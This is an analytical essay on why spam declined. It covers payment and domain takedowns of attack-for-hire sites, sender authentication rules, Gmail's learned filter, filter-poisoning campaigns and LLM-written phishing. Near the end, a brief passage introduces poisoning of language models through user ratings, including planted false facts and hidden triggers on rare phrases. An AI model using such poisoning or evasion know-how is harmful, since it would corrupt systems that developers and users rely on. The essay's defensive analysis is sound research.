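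The site owners could not easily buy a proper merchant account. Karami and colleagues estimated that one would cost an illicit business about $25,000 to $50,000, including capital, fees and possible fines, and a well-known attack site had earned only about $35,000 in 18 months. PayPal accounts were much easier to open, so defenders had to find and close new ones every few days. The researchers doubted the effect would last without constant monitoring. Some sites had already begun to hide their addresses from PayPal or take payment only after a private exchange with the customer.

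Police mostly seized the sites' domain names and arrested operators. Collier and colleagues estimated the effects of police actions using data from decoy machines that imitate the misconfigured servers these sites use to multiply their traffic. Their model compares the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the trend and the season. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar methods and more sources of data to study the seizures of 2022 and 2023.

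| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a hacking forum closed its section for attack sellers | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| April 2018: police seized one large site and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| December 2018: the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
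| December 2022: the FBI seized 49 domains | 20 to 40% | about 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| May 2023: police seized 13 domains | no significant fall | | Vu and colleagues |

Of the 48 sites whose domains the FBI seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 sites in the May 2023 action returned. The returning sites struggled to regain their visitors, and after the first action traffic to the new addresses was 80 to 90% below the old level. Attacks recovered anyway, largely because small new sites opened. The two biggest sites had survived both actions. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, when the FBI acted in both 2018 and 2022, so the seizures may have achieved less than the table suggests. *Taking Down Booters*, on the Cambridge group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives another reason for seizing sites, which is that customers may stop buying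 if they fear the next site is one of the fake ones that British police also ran.

The evidence from this market doesn't show which method works better, because nobody measured both the same way. The PayPal researchers counted lost accounts and closed sites, but not attacks. The decoy data begin in 2014, too late for a proper comparison of attacks before and after the PayPal campaign. After the 2022 seizures, 23 of 48 sites closed for good, compared with seven of 23 after the PayPal campaign. But attacks recovered within about six weeks of the seizures, so the number of closed sites is a poor measure of how much harm continues. The same caution applies to the count of closed software programs in *Priceless*.

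There is little long-term evidence that cutting off PayPal shrank the trade. vDOS reportedly earned more than $600,000 in the two years before its operators' arrest in September 2016, most or all of it after the PayPal campaign. Attacks in most of the countries that Collier and colleagues compared stayed level until the start of 2017, then grew steadily through 2018. Closing payment accounts raised the sites' costs while the closures continued, but enough sites survived to meet demand.

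### Private companies deciding who may sell

No court has to approve the closure of a merchant account. Visa describes its help to brand owners as voluntary and reserves the right to choose which complaints it accepts. Two networks carry most card payments to these shops, so a seller excluded by both can hardly trade with the public. Critics object that this turns private companies into regulators who answer to neither voters nor judges. In July 2025 the online game shops Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games, many of them lawful, under pressure from payment companies. The developers lost sales, though no court had found that they broke the law.

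Defenders of payment interventions can reply that a complaint about counterfeits is much narrower than the objection to the adult games, which was about their content and did not depend on anyone's trademark. The brand owner has to show that it holds the trademark or copyright, and that its rights forbid the sale in a country where the shop is based or sells. Someone has to sign the complaint under penalty of perjury. The seller can answer, and if the answer raises a real doubt about whether the sale is unlawful, Visa tells the brand owner to take it up with the seller or its bank. Visa may also make the brand owner pay the costs of the dispute.

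The reply works for pirated software and fake watches, but it has two weaknesses. Visa itself decides whether a dispute is genuine, and a bank that faces fines has good reason to drop a lawful shop rather than argue for it. The rule that only brand owners may complain also protects dishonest sellers as well as honest ones, and OmegabidSoft and CD OEM survived because of it. The networks could have closed both programs if they had been willing to act on anyone's complaint, or on their own judgement of what a shop should sell, but that would have exposed lawful sellers to the treatment that the makers of adult games received.

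## Sender authentication, from voluntary standard to condition of delivery

A spam shop that lost its bank account had to pay for another, but spammers could fake a sender's name for free because the original mail system let any computer write any address in the "From" line. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let mail providers check the name. Engineers had published the first two by 2007, and a group of companies published the third in 2012. Senders could ignore all three with little consequence until Gmail began to require authentication in November 2022, more than a decade after spam volume had collapsed.

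### A genuine message and a forged one

Suppose a bank owns the domain harbourbank.example and emails a statement to a customer's Gmail account. The message carries two sender addresses. One is the envelope address, which the sending machine gives when it connects and where failure notices go. The other is the From address, the only one the customer sees. Here both addresses end in harbourbank.example.

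For the SPF (Sender Policy Framework) check, Gmail looks up the envelope domain in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The bank has published a list there of the machines that may send its mail. The statement came from one of them, so it passes. For DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server signs each message with a secret key, and Gmail checks the signature with the matching public key, which the bank publishes in the DNS. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.

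DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties these results to the address that the customer sees. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) explains that SPF or DKIM must pass for a domain that matches the one in the From address, a match called alignment. The bank's statement passes on both counts.

A criminal sends the same customer a message from "security@harbourbank.example". If he puts the bank's domain in the envelope, SPF fails, because the bank's list does not include his machine. So he puts his own domain, parcel-offers.example, in the envelope and signs the message with that domain's key. SPF and DKIM both pass even though the customer sees the bank's name, because neither check covers the From address, as *Forward Pass* (2023) explains. The message fails DMARC, because parcel-offers.example does not match harbourbank.example.

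Gmail's response then depends partly on a policy the bank publishes in its DMARC record. The bank can choose "none" to request no action, "quarantine" to ask the provider to treat the message as spam, or "reject" to ask the provider to refuse it. The bank can also ask providers for reports on mail that uses its name.

The criminal can also register harbourbank-alerts.example and use it in the envelope, the signature and the From address. All three checks correctly pass, because the message does come from the domain it names.

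### Why the standards spread slowly

Publishing the records took work, and a company that left one of its own machines off the list could lose legitimate mail. The benefit depended on providers acting on the records, and providers had a good reason not to.

In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) studied mail that had reached business accounts protected by the security company Barracuda, whose classifiers labelled the phishing. In January 2020, 30.0% of about two billion clean emails passed DMARC, against 10.4% of 218,079 phishing emails. If the recipients' provider had refused every email that did not pass, it would have stopped nine in ten of the phishing emails but also seven in ten of the clean ones, about 1.4 billion messages.

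Authentication results were a poor indicator of phishing, even as one signal among many. Phishing made up about one in 9,200 of all messages and about one in 7,200 of those that did not pass DMARC. SPF and DKIM both passed for 10.0% of clean messages and 10.1% of phishing messages.

Many providers therefore checked mail but delivered it even when it failed. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports a test in which researchers sent forged messages to accounts at different providers. Depending on the forged address, 56% to 100% reached the inbox at providers with no checks, 43% to 77% at providers that checked only SPF and DKIM, and 3% to 61% at those that also checked DMARC. Forgeries of facebook.com, which had a "reject" policy, almost never got through where the provider checked DMARC.

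Forgery thus became difficult only when the domain's owner published a strict policy and the recipient's provider followed it, so neither gained much by acting alone.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require

A provider with billions of users can change this by refusing unauthenticated mail, because senders who do nothing then can't reach those users. Gmail's first general requirement was mild. According to Trend Micro, from November 2022 senders needed either SPF or DKIM.

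In October 2023, Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders to Gmail, starting in February 2024 (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, though the DMARC policy can be "none". The domain in the From address must align with the SPF or DKIM domain. Marketing mail must let people unsubscribe with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines* also require an encrypted connection and matching DNS entries for the sending server's name and IP address.

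A bulk sender is anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Google adds up mail from all parts of a domain, so 2,500 messages from a company's main domain and 2,500 from its promotions subdomain together reach the threshold. A sender who reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently.

Google phased in the penalties. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of failing mail, which allowed the sending server to try again. Google told senders that it would begin rejecting mail in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. Since November 2025 it has been stepping up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections.

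Unlike the other checks, which establish who sent a message, the complaint limit depends on whether recipients wanted it. Each day, Google calculates the share of a sender's mail that recipients have reported as spam. It asks senders to keep this rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Google doesn't automatically refuse mail from a bulk sender above 0.3%, but less of it reaches the inbox, and the sender can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

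Yahoo and Microsoft adopted much the same requirements, though they count senders differently.

| Provider | Who counts as a bulk sender | Start | Penalty for failing the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Close to 5,000 messages or more in a day | February 2024 | Spam folder, or temporary or permanent refusal |
| Yahoo | "A significant volume", with no published number | February 2024 | Spam folder or refusal |
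| Outlook.com | More than 5,000 messages a day | 5 May 2025 | Junk folder or refusal |

Yahoo's *FAQs* add that forged mail using a company's name counts towards that company's volume, which gives the company a reason to publish a stricter policy than "none". Yahoo also applies a 0.3% complaint limit, according to Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*.

Microsoft's accounts of its penalty differ. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describe the junk folder as the first step and refusal as a later possibility. But Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes a decision to refuse failing mail outright, so that neither side would wonder why a message was in the junk folder. Puneeth's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), the company's announcement, dates a change in the penalty to 29 April, less than a week before the rules took effect.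 Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, a help page for senders whose mail has bounced, also describes refusal.

### What the requirements changed

Kumaran reported that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after the first requirement. This figure does not measure the change in spam. The number of unauthenticated messages would fall if legitimate senders or spammers set up SPF, or if Gmail refused such mail, and Kumaran doesn't separate these causes.

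He did write that the change had helped to block "billions of malicious messages with higher precision". Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so if "billions" means fewer than that over the whole period, the gain was less than one ordinary day's blocking. The higher precision may matter more, because once most honest senders authenticate their mail, a filter can treat the remaining unauthenticated mail more harshly and make fewer mistakes.

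Senders responded to the 2024 deadline. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of that year. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, complained that most marketers had chosen the "none" policy and asked for no reports, which technically complied with the rules.

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), an independent scan of the DNS, found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains, a clear increase on earlier measurements. The figure was 60.2% among the top million domains, and 79.3% among those of them that could receive mail. To prevent forgery, more than half of the domains that had an SPF record but no server for incoming mail used the record to declare that nobody may send mail in their name.

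DMARC adoption lags behind. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports a 2025 survey by EasyDMARC, another vendor, in which 52.2% of the 1.8 million leading domains had no DMARC record. Only 7.7% used "reject", the strictest policy, according to EasyDMARC's *92% of Top Email Domains Remain Unprotected Against Phishing*. Large providers had required bulk senders to publish a record but let them choose the policy, and most adopters stopped at "none".

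DMARCPulse, a vendor's blog, cites a Cloudflare analysis of 450 million emails in which nearly 46% failed DMARC, and argues that many of these were legitimate. A provider that refused every message that failed would still block a good deal of wanted mail.

The most striking claimed benefit is in the EasyDMARC survey, where the proportion of phishing emails accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%. BetaNews links the fall to strict national mandates, but the American mandate covers federal agencies and dates from 2017, so the bulk-sender rules fit the timing better. EasyDMARC sells sender authentication services, and a fall this large and fast needs confirmation from a source that doesn't.

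Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). The bulk-sender rules took effect between those two seasons. Wen credits security features that Gmail launched during the year, especially new AI models, and gives no separate figure for authentication.

### Spam that passes the checks

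Spammers can meet the rules as easily as anyone else. Cloudflare reported in 2023 that 89% of unwanted messages passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Dark Reading's *3 Major Email Security Standards Prove Too Porous for the Task* clarifies that this means at least one of the three. The forged bank message would be included, because it passed SPF for the criminal's own domain. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often DMARC fails to catch a forgery.

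The security company Darktrace found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). That is about six times the 10.4% that Luo and colleagues found for January 2020. Criminals may have begun to authenticate their mail as providers demanded it, but the two figures come from companies with different customers and different ways of detecting phishing, so the comparison is only weak evidence of that.

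The checks can produce these numbers while working correctly, because a pass shows only that a domain's owner authorised the message, and the owner may be a criminal. Authentication helps against such senders indirectly, by letting the provider link their messages to a domain. A provider that can identify only the sending machine has to learn about hundreds of thousands of infected computers one at a time. If the spam has to carry a domain its sender controls, complaints about messages from all those computers count against that domain. Yahoo now sends its complaint reports to the owner of the signing domain and no longer offers them by internet address.

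How much an authentication requirement hurts a spammer depends on how many messages he can send from each domain. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign brought in about $3.93 per million messages, and a domain bought in bulk in 2010 cost up to about $1. If a spammer with that income changed domains every 5,000 messages to stay below the bulk threshold, domains at $1 each would cost him $200 per million messages, about 50 times his income. He would have to send roughly 250,000 messages from each domain to cover its price.

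A new domain also has no history. Google advises senders to start with small volumes and increase them slowly, and it enforces its rules faster on new domains. Waiting for a domain to become trusted may therefore be a greater burden for a spammer than buying it.

This arithmetic hurts cheap bulk advertising but hardly affects phishing, since one emptied bank account can pay for hundreds of domains. Cloudflare found newly registered domains in 30% of the threats it detected. Other criminals send through networks or accounts that already have good reputations. Luo and colleagues traced more than a third of the phishing in their data to highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, whose other mail was overwhelmingly benign. A message from a hijacked account also passes every check, and complaints about it count against the account's innocent owner.

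Luo and colleagues did find a use for reputation that keeps up with such changes. They worked with Barracuda to build a detector that tracked how much phishing each network was currently sending. Over four and a half months, it caught 3 to 5% more attacks that the company's other classifiers had missed.

### Whether authentication lowered spam volume

Enforcement of sender authentication could not have caused the main fall in spam, most of which was over by June 2011. DMARC did not exist yet, and Gmail's first general authentication requirement came more than eleven years later.

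Voluntary use of SPF and DKIM could have helped earlier, but it is a weak explanation for the sharp fall in spam when SpamIt closed, because senders adopted them gradually. Even in January 2020, most of the clean mail that Luo and colleagues studied could not pass DMARC, so providers in 2010 could hardly have used the checks to refuse mail on a large scale. Pharmacy spam also did not need a forged name, since customers who wanted cheap pills had no reason to care whether the sender's address was real.

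No published series covering the period since 2022 uses a consistent method to compare spam volume before and after the rules. Delivered spam could fall while spam volume stayed the same, because spammers can keep sending mail that Gmail refuses. There is therefore little evidence for authentication's part in the common claim that takedowns, payment interventions and authentication together did more than classifiers. Authentication did make it much harder to impersonate a protected domain.

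### What the rules cost honest senders

Gmail requires only SPF or DKIM from senders below the bulk threshold, so a person writing to friends through a large mail service doesn't need to do anything. The burden falls on small organisations that run their own mail or send newsletters. A charity that mails 5,000 Gmail subscribers even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 rules.

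Small senders are also more likely to reach the complaint limit by chance. If Google divides complaints by messages sent, 15 complaints about a mailing of 5,000 reach 0.3%. A newsletter of that size that draws complaints from 0.2% of its readers on average would get at least 15 in about one mailing in twelve. A retailer that has the same average but mails a million people would almost never reach the equivalent 3,000.

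Forwarding causes another difficulty, because forwarded mail arrives from the forwarder's machine, which the original sender's SPF record does not list. DKIM may still pass, unless the forwarder alters the text, as a mailing list does when it adds a footer. In a comment on Microsoft's announcement, one customer wrote that a ticket seller's verification email had never reached an address he had forwarded to Outlook.com for years. He assumed, without proof, that Microsoft had refused it. Another commenter said that refusals were disrupting his business even though his mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and a reader suggested that his domains were out of alignment.

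Yahoo tells other providers to reject mail that uses its addresses but fails the authentication checks. It admits that this interferes with some long-standing uses that the address's owner has authorised. For example, if a club secretary sends a newsletter from a yahoo.com address through an outside service, that legitimate mail can fail the checks just as a forger's would.

Kumaran replies that the rules are "basic email hygiene", that many senders already met most of them, and that Google gave guidance before enforcing them. Google also exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the alignment rule, and asks forwarders to add a record of the checks a message passed before reaching them. Microsoft can argue that senders at least learn what went wrong when it refuses a message, but not when it puts the message in a junk folder.

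These replies address the complaint about the burden on senders better than the complaint about errors. Setting up the records is a small job, done once, and the sender then has to maintain them. But a sender who breaks the rules by mistake also loses access to Google's help with delivery, and can't take the mail elsewhere because the recipients chose the provider.

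## Gmail's learned filter and what classifiers contributed

Authentication lets a mail provider check which domain a message came from, but the provider still has to decide whether the recipient wants the message. Gmail, which Google launched in 2004, makes that decision partly with classifiers trained on its users' reports. Google claims Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that is even roughly right, filtering has done more for Gmail's users than any takedown did. It is harder to establish whether filtering also made spammers send less.

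### How the filter learns from users

Around 2007, the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen described Gmail's filter in *The War Against Spam*. Gmail kept a running count of the spam and the wanted mail from each source, such as an IP address or a domain, based on the filter's own verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It turned these counts into a reputation score and immediately labelled mail from the worst sources as spam. It examined other messages with hand-written rules and with rules that a learning program had worked out from millions of examples.

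Google treats any email the recipient doesn't want as spam, so the same newsletter can be spam for one person but not another. Google (2007) encouraged users who were unsure about a message to report it if they had not asked for it.

Most people rarely report messages, which makes their reports hard to use as training data. Suppose a new campaign puts 10,000 messages into inboxes and 100 recipients report it. A program that treated unreported mail as wanted would learn from 9,900 copies labelled as wanted and 100 labelled as spam. To avoid this, Taylor and colleagues chose training examples by rules of thumb. They also used methods that can learn from unlabelled mail.

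Few users look in the spam folder for messages the filter put there by mistake, so genuine "Not Spam" clicks are scarce. A spammer who can produce false ones may therefore have a lot of influence on the filter.

### What the 99.9% figure measures

In October 2023 Kumaran wrote that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, which implies that about 15 million a day got through. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* puts the number of users at 1.8 billion, so the average user would get one every four months. Someone who gets one a week is getting about 17 times the average.

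Google can count the messages Gmail blocks, but it has to estimate the spam Gmail misses, because nobody checks every message in every inbox. Suppose Gmail blocks 15 billion messages and misses 45 million, and users report a third of the missed ones. If Google counted only the reported messages as misses, it would calculate a catch rate of 99.9%, when the actual rate was 99.7% and users were getting three times as much spam as Google had counted. Kumaran does not explain how Google makes its estimate.

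The figure also leaves out wanted mail that the filter blocks, so a filter that refused every message would score 100%. It counts an unwanted advertisement the same as an email that empties someone's bank account. It also covers more than the classifiers, since a Google security white paper credits the result to machine-learning models "in conjunction with our other protections".

Google's claim that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam is imprecise, as an improvement announced in 2019 shows. Google was already making that claim when a new model built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, began blocking close to 100 million more spam messages a day, according to CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019). If those messages had previously reached inboxes and made up no more than the missing 0.1%, Gmail must have been receiving at least 100 billion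 spam messages a day. But *Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats* (Zand and Eranti, 2017) put the number blocked at over 10 million a minute, or about 14.4 billion a day. At that volume, the earlier rate could have been no better than about 99.3%, unless another part of the system would have stopped many of the extra messages anyway.

The gain for each user was small. Firstpost (2019) pointed out that Gmail had 1.5 billion users, which works out at one extra blocked message per person every 15 days. The new model helped most with hard cases such as spam in images, hidden content and mail from newly created domains.

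Google's published figure for the spam Gmail blocks has hardly changed since 2017. *Email that keeps your private information safe*, a current Google product page, puts it at nearly 10 million messages a minute. The amount of spam sent to Gmail may have stayed flat, or Google may not have updated a round number.

The best outside check of Gmail's filter comes from the 2008 Storm experiment, in which fewer than one in 10,000 pharmacy messages reached the inboxes of the researchers' Gmail accounts. That means more than 99.9% were kept out, but the result is old and covers only one campaign and a few test accounts.

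### Volume and accuracy multiply

The spam that users see depends on how much arrives and how much the filter misses:

delivered spam = spam volume × (1 − share caught)

If a provider receives 1 billion spam messages a day and catches 99.9%, 1 million reach inboxes. If spammers double the volume, the provider has to halve the share it misses, catching 99.95%, to keep the number at 1 million.

Smaller surges in spam happen every year. Google blocked 231 billion spam and phishing emails in the two weeks before one holiday season, about 10% more than usual, according to Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*. That is 16.5 billion a day, up from the usual 15 billion. If the filter still caught 99.9%, delivered spam also rose by 10%, an increase of about 1.5 million messages a day.

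The strongest case for classifiers comes from the same formula. A provider that goes from catching 99% of spam to catching 99.9% cuts delivered spam by 90%. Symantec's estimates of spam volume fell by between 70% and 83% from July 2010 to June 2011, depending on which figure for the peak is right. Catching an extra 0.9 percentage points of spam can therefore reduce what users receive by more than the whole fall in volume did. The two changes together would cut delivered spam by at least 97%.

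Without filtering, the average Gmail user would get about eight spam messages a day. Part of the filter failed on 24 January 2026, when a temporary fault set off a flood of automatic retries that overloaded the spam checks. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports high failure rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes. About 3 billion spam messages would normally arrive in that time. Users saw banners warning that Gmail had not scanned a message, and TechRepublic described promotional mail landing in main inboxes and warnings appearing on mail from trusted senders. The incident shows how much users rely on the filter, but its effect can't be measured from the incident because Google did not publish how much spam got through.

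### How spammers get past a filter, and how it responds

Filters seemed to have won once before. *Spam is Back*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), recalls that a venture capitalist had called spam a solved problem, and that within six months spam volume had doubled. Spammers had begun to send from botnets, add random text, and put their messages in images that word-based filters could not read. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) describes what looks like the same surge, reporting that spam reaching Google's filtering service for businesses had risen by more than 163% since September 2006, when botnets took off.

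A spammer can also send several drafts to a Gmail account of his own and use the one that reaches the inbox. Taylor and colleagues gave this as a reason not to sort the spam folder by how spam-like each message was, because the order would show him which draft had come closest to reaching the inbox.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer added an invisible first attachment full of links to reputable domains, so the filter processed good links that the reader never saw. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, recommends giving attackers little feedback, delaying it, and limiting how many messages they can test.

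He also recommends combining different kinds of detector. If three detectors each miss 10% of spam and their mistakes are independent, only one spam message in 1,000 gets past all three. Real detectors miss some of the same messages, and a spammer who tests his drafts looks for those. But getting a message past all of them is still harder than getting it past one.

Retraining works against a trick only after it has appeared in the data. According to Taylor and colleagues, determined spammers can change a campaign's text and senders every hour. In 2007 Google wrote that it could usually respond to a new kind of spam within a few hours, but sometimes needed days or weeks. The first recipients of a new campaign are therefore the least protected, and their reports help protect later recipients.

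### Attempts to mistrain the filter

A filter that learns from reports can also learn from false reports. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the open-source filter SpamBayes useless. An attacker could also make it block particular messages that the victim wanted.

Spammers have tried this on real services. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several companies over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail, its webmail service. It alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). An associate had defended the mailings by pointing out that many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox (Virus Bulletin, 2010). Microsoft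 believed that those moves came from the fake accounts.

Other spammers used hijacked accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots used compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes kept the spammers' IP addresses in good standing for longer. By grouping accounts that behaved alike, they identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised, nearly ten times as many as earlier methods found. Their false-positive rate was 0.17%. If that is a share of all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000.

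Gmail faced the same kind of attack. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and there were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether any of them changed how the filter classified email.

His main defence is to limit how much any small group of users or addresses can contribute to the training data. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts that each file 1,000 false reports. If Google used every report, the spammer would supply a million false examples. If it used at most five from each account, he would supply 5,000, and would need 200,000 accounts to supply a million again. The Microsoft case and the webmail study show that some spammers could get that many accounts, but they had to buy, open or hijack them.

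Bursztein also advises comparing each new model with the old one on the same mail before releasing it, and testing it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages. These checks can catch a large shift, but they might miss a slow campaign that changes the filter's judgement of one kind of message if the collection contains no similar messages.

False reports can also hurt honest senders. Bursztein reproduces a criminal forum post offering to use Google against a competitor, and advises against letting complaints trigger a penalty directly. A rival with 15 fake accounts could push a newsletter with 5,000 readers to Gmail's complaint limit for bulk senders, unless Google discounted his reports.

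### Did better filters make spam unprofitable?

A botnet owner who pays almost nothing for each extra message can make up for better filtering by sending more, but only up to a point. If filters let through a tenth as many messages, he has to send ten times as many to reach the same number of inboxes, which may mean infecting ten times as many computers while blocklists keep adding them. He may quit instead. On this view, filters had already made the trade barely profitable when takedowns and closed accounts ended it.

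Edwards and colleagues suggested that adaptive filters caused the lasting change in their spam-trap data in late 2010. Google's anti-spam team once claimed that attempts to spam Gmail users had levelled off and begun to fall slightly. Neowin, a technology news site, reported the claim and complained that the team gave no numbers.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation. Gmail was already stopping nearly all of Storm's pharmacy spam in 2008, two years before worldwide volume peaked. Volume then fell too suddenly to be explained by filters, which improve gradually and at different times at different providers. Clayton also found that McColo's botnets had kept sending huge amounts of mail that simple checks already stopped, so blocking evidently hadn't led their operators to send less.

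Most of Storm's buyers seem to have had weakly filtered mailboxes at other providers. If those people later moved to Gmail or a similar service, the pool of buyers would have shrunk even if no classifier had improved. Nobody seems to have measured this shift, but it would have caused a slow decline over many years, so it better explains why pharmacy spam did not return to its old level than why it fell suddenly in 2010 and 2011.

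Filters are probably the main reason Gmail's users see so little spam in their inboxes, but there isn't much evidence that filters started the collapse in spam volume.

### Reputation and authentication inside the filter

Gmail's filter combines classifiers with other methods, so it is difficult to divide the credit between them. Bursztein lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier among its parts. The reputation scores depend partly on the classifiers, whose verdicts feed into the counts of spam from each source. The scores for domains also rely on authentication, which ties a message to the domain it names.

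Measures outside the filter can also make it more accurate. When a takedown disconnects a botnet, its customers have to send from other machines, some of which have a worse sending history or none. A filter that weighs reputation may then catch more spam even if the text of the messages is the same. In a before-and-after comparison, this gain would look like an improvement in the classifier.

Spammers respond by exploiting other senders' reputations. Taylor and colleagues saw them move to free email services as providers began to check SPF and DKIM, because mail from those services passed the checks and came from a respected domain. The services tried to block automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, distorted-text puzzles that people solve more easily than software does. Spammers got other people to solve the puzzles, paying some and tricking others.

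Sending spam through a legitimate company's service still works. Kaspersky found that in 2025 scammers were using OpenAI's feature for inviting colleagues to a team, so their messages came from genuine OpenAI addresses. The sender's address then gives little sign of spam, and a filter has to judge the text. The company whose feature the scammers abuse can often act with less effort, by limiting invitations from new accounts.

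Google could try to measure what the classifiers add by running the same mail through its filter with and without the reputation and authentication data. The result would be inconclusive, because if Gmail really ignored reputation, spammers would go back to cheap, disreputable machines and the mail would change.

### Spam written by language models

Spammers can now use language models to reword their emails easily. To estimate how often they do, researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company. They ran software that detects machine-written text on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the researchers could use those to measure how often the software mistook human writing for machine writing. By April 2025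 language models were writing 51% of the spam, but only 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain a payment, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

Despite the title, the 51% applies to emails that Barracuda had already identified as unwanted, not to the spam in people's inboxes. If machine-written spam escapes detection more often than other spam, the true share is higher.

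Spammers used language models mainly to improve their grammar and to write several versions of the same message. The AI-written emails were no more urgent in tone than those written by people. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports that Wei Hao, the study's lead author, expected the polished text to make spam harder to detect, while his co-author Asaf Cidon thought defenders still had effective answers.

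Tests of filters on rewritten text support Hao. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a study in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered detection by Gmail's filter, the open-source filter SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten phishing detectors on human-written and machine-written messages, and nine did worse on the machine-written collections. On a scale where 1 means perfect classification and 0 means no better than chance, the detector that did best on human-written mail fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

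Language models may not explain all of that drop, because the collections differed in other ways too. The researchers also didn't retrain the detectors. Gmail's filter keeps learning, and it can use the sender's reputation, which rewriting a message doesn't change.

A detector that relies on familiar wording is easier to evade. Chen and colleagues found that the machine-written phishing messages a leading commercial detector missed were much less likely to sound urgent, mention an account or ask for information than those it caught. Barracuda reported that real attackers had not yet dropped the urgent tone, so filters may have been doing better than they would if attackers did.

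Laboratory accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier would work in practice. Teesside University describes one that used writing style to spot machine-written phishing with 96% accuracy, but the researchers had only 63 emails. Even if that figure held up, a 4% error rate on wanted mail would mean losing one message in 25. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers keep publishing near-perfect results while phishing remains unsolved in practice.

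The cost of rewriting matters more to some criminals than to others. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $3.93 per million messages, less than a thousandth of a cent each. A spammer earning that little could not pay for a new text for every recipient, but he could pay for a few dozen versions and send each to many people. The reworded copies that Barracuda found are consistent with this.

A phisher can afford to tailor each message because one victim may be worth thousands of dollars. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 people, researchers searched the web for information about each participant and had a model write each one a personal email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the generic version. If criminals sent the same number of messages and each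 one delivered drew three times the clicks, a filter that now catches 99.9% would have to catch about 99.97% to keep total clicks the same.

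## Language models that learn from users: how far robust learning protects them

Spammers tried to mistrain Gmail's filter by marking their own mail as not spam. Anyone who rates a chatbot's answers could try to mistrain it in a similar way if the developer trains on those ratings. A spam filter only learns to sort mail, but a language model can learn a false fact, a careless coding habit, or a hidden response to a rare phrase. Researchers have planted all three in models far smaller than today's leading ones, using a few hundred examples each time. Developers can use training methods that limit the damage, known as robust learning, but the guarantees hold only while hostile examples stay below some threshold.

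### How a chatbot learns from its users

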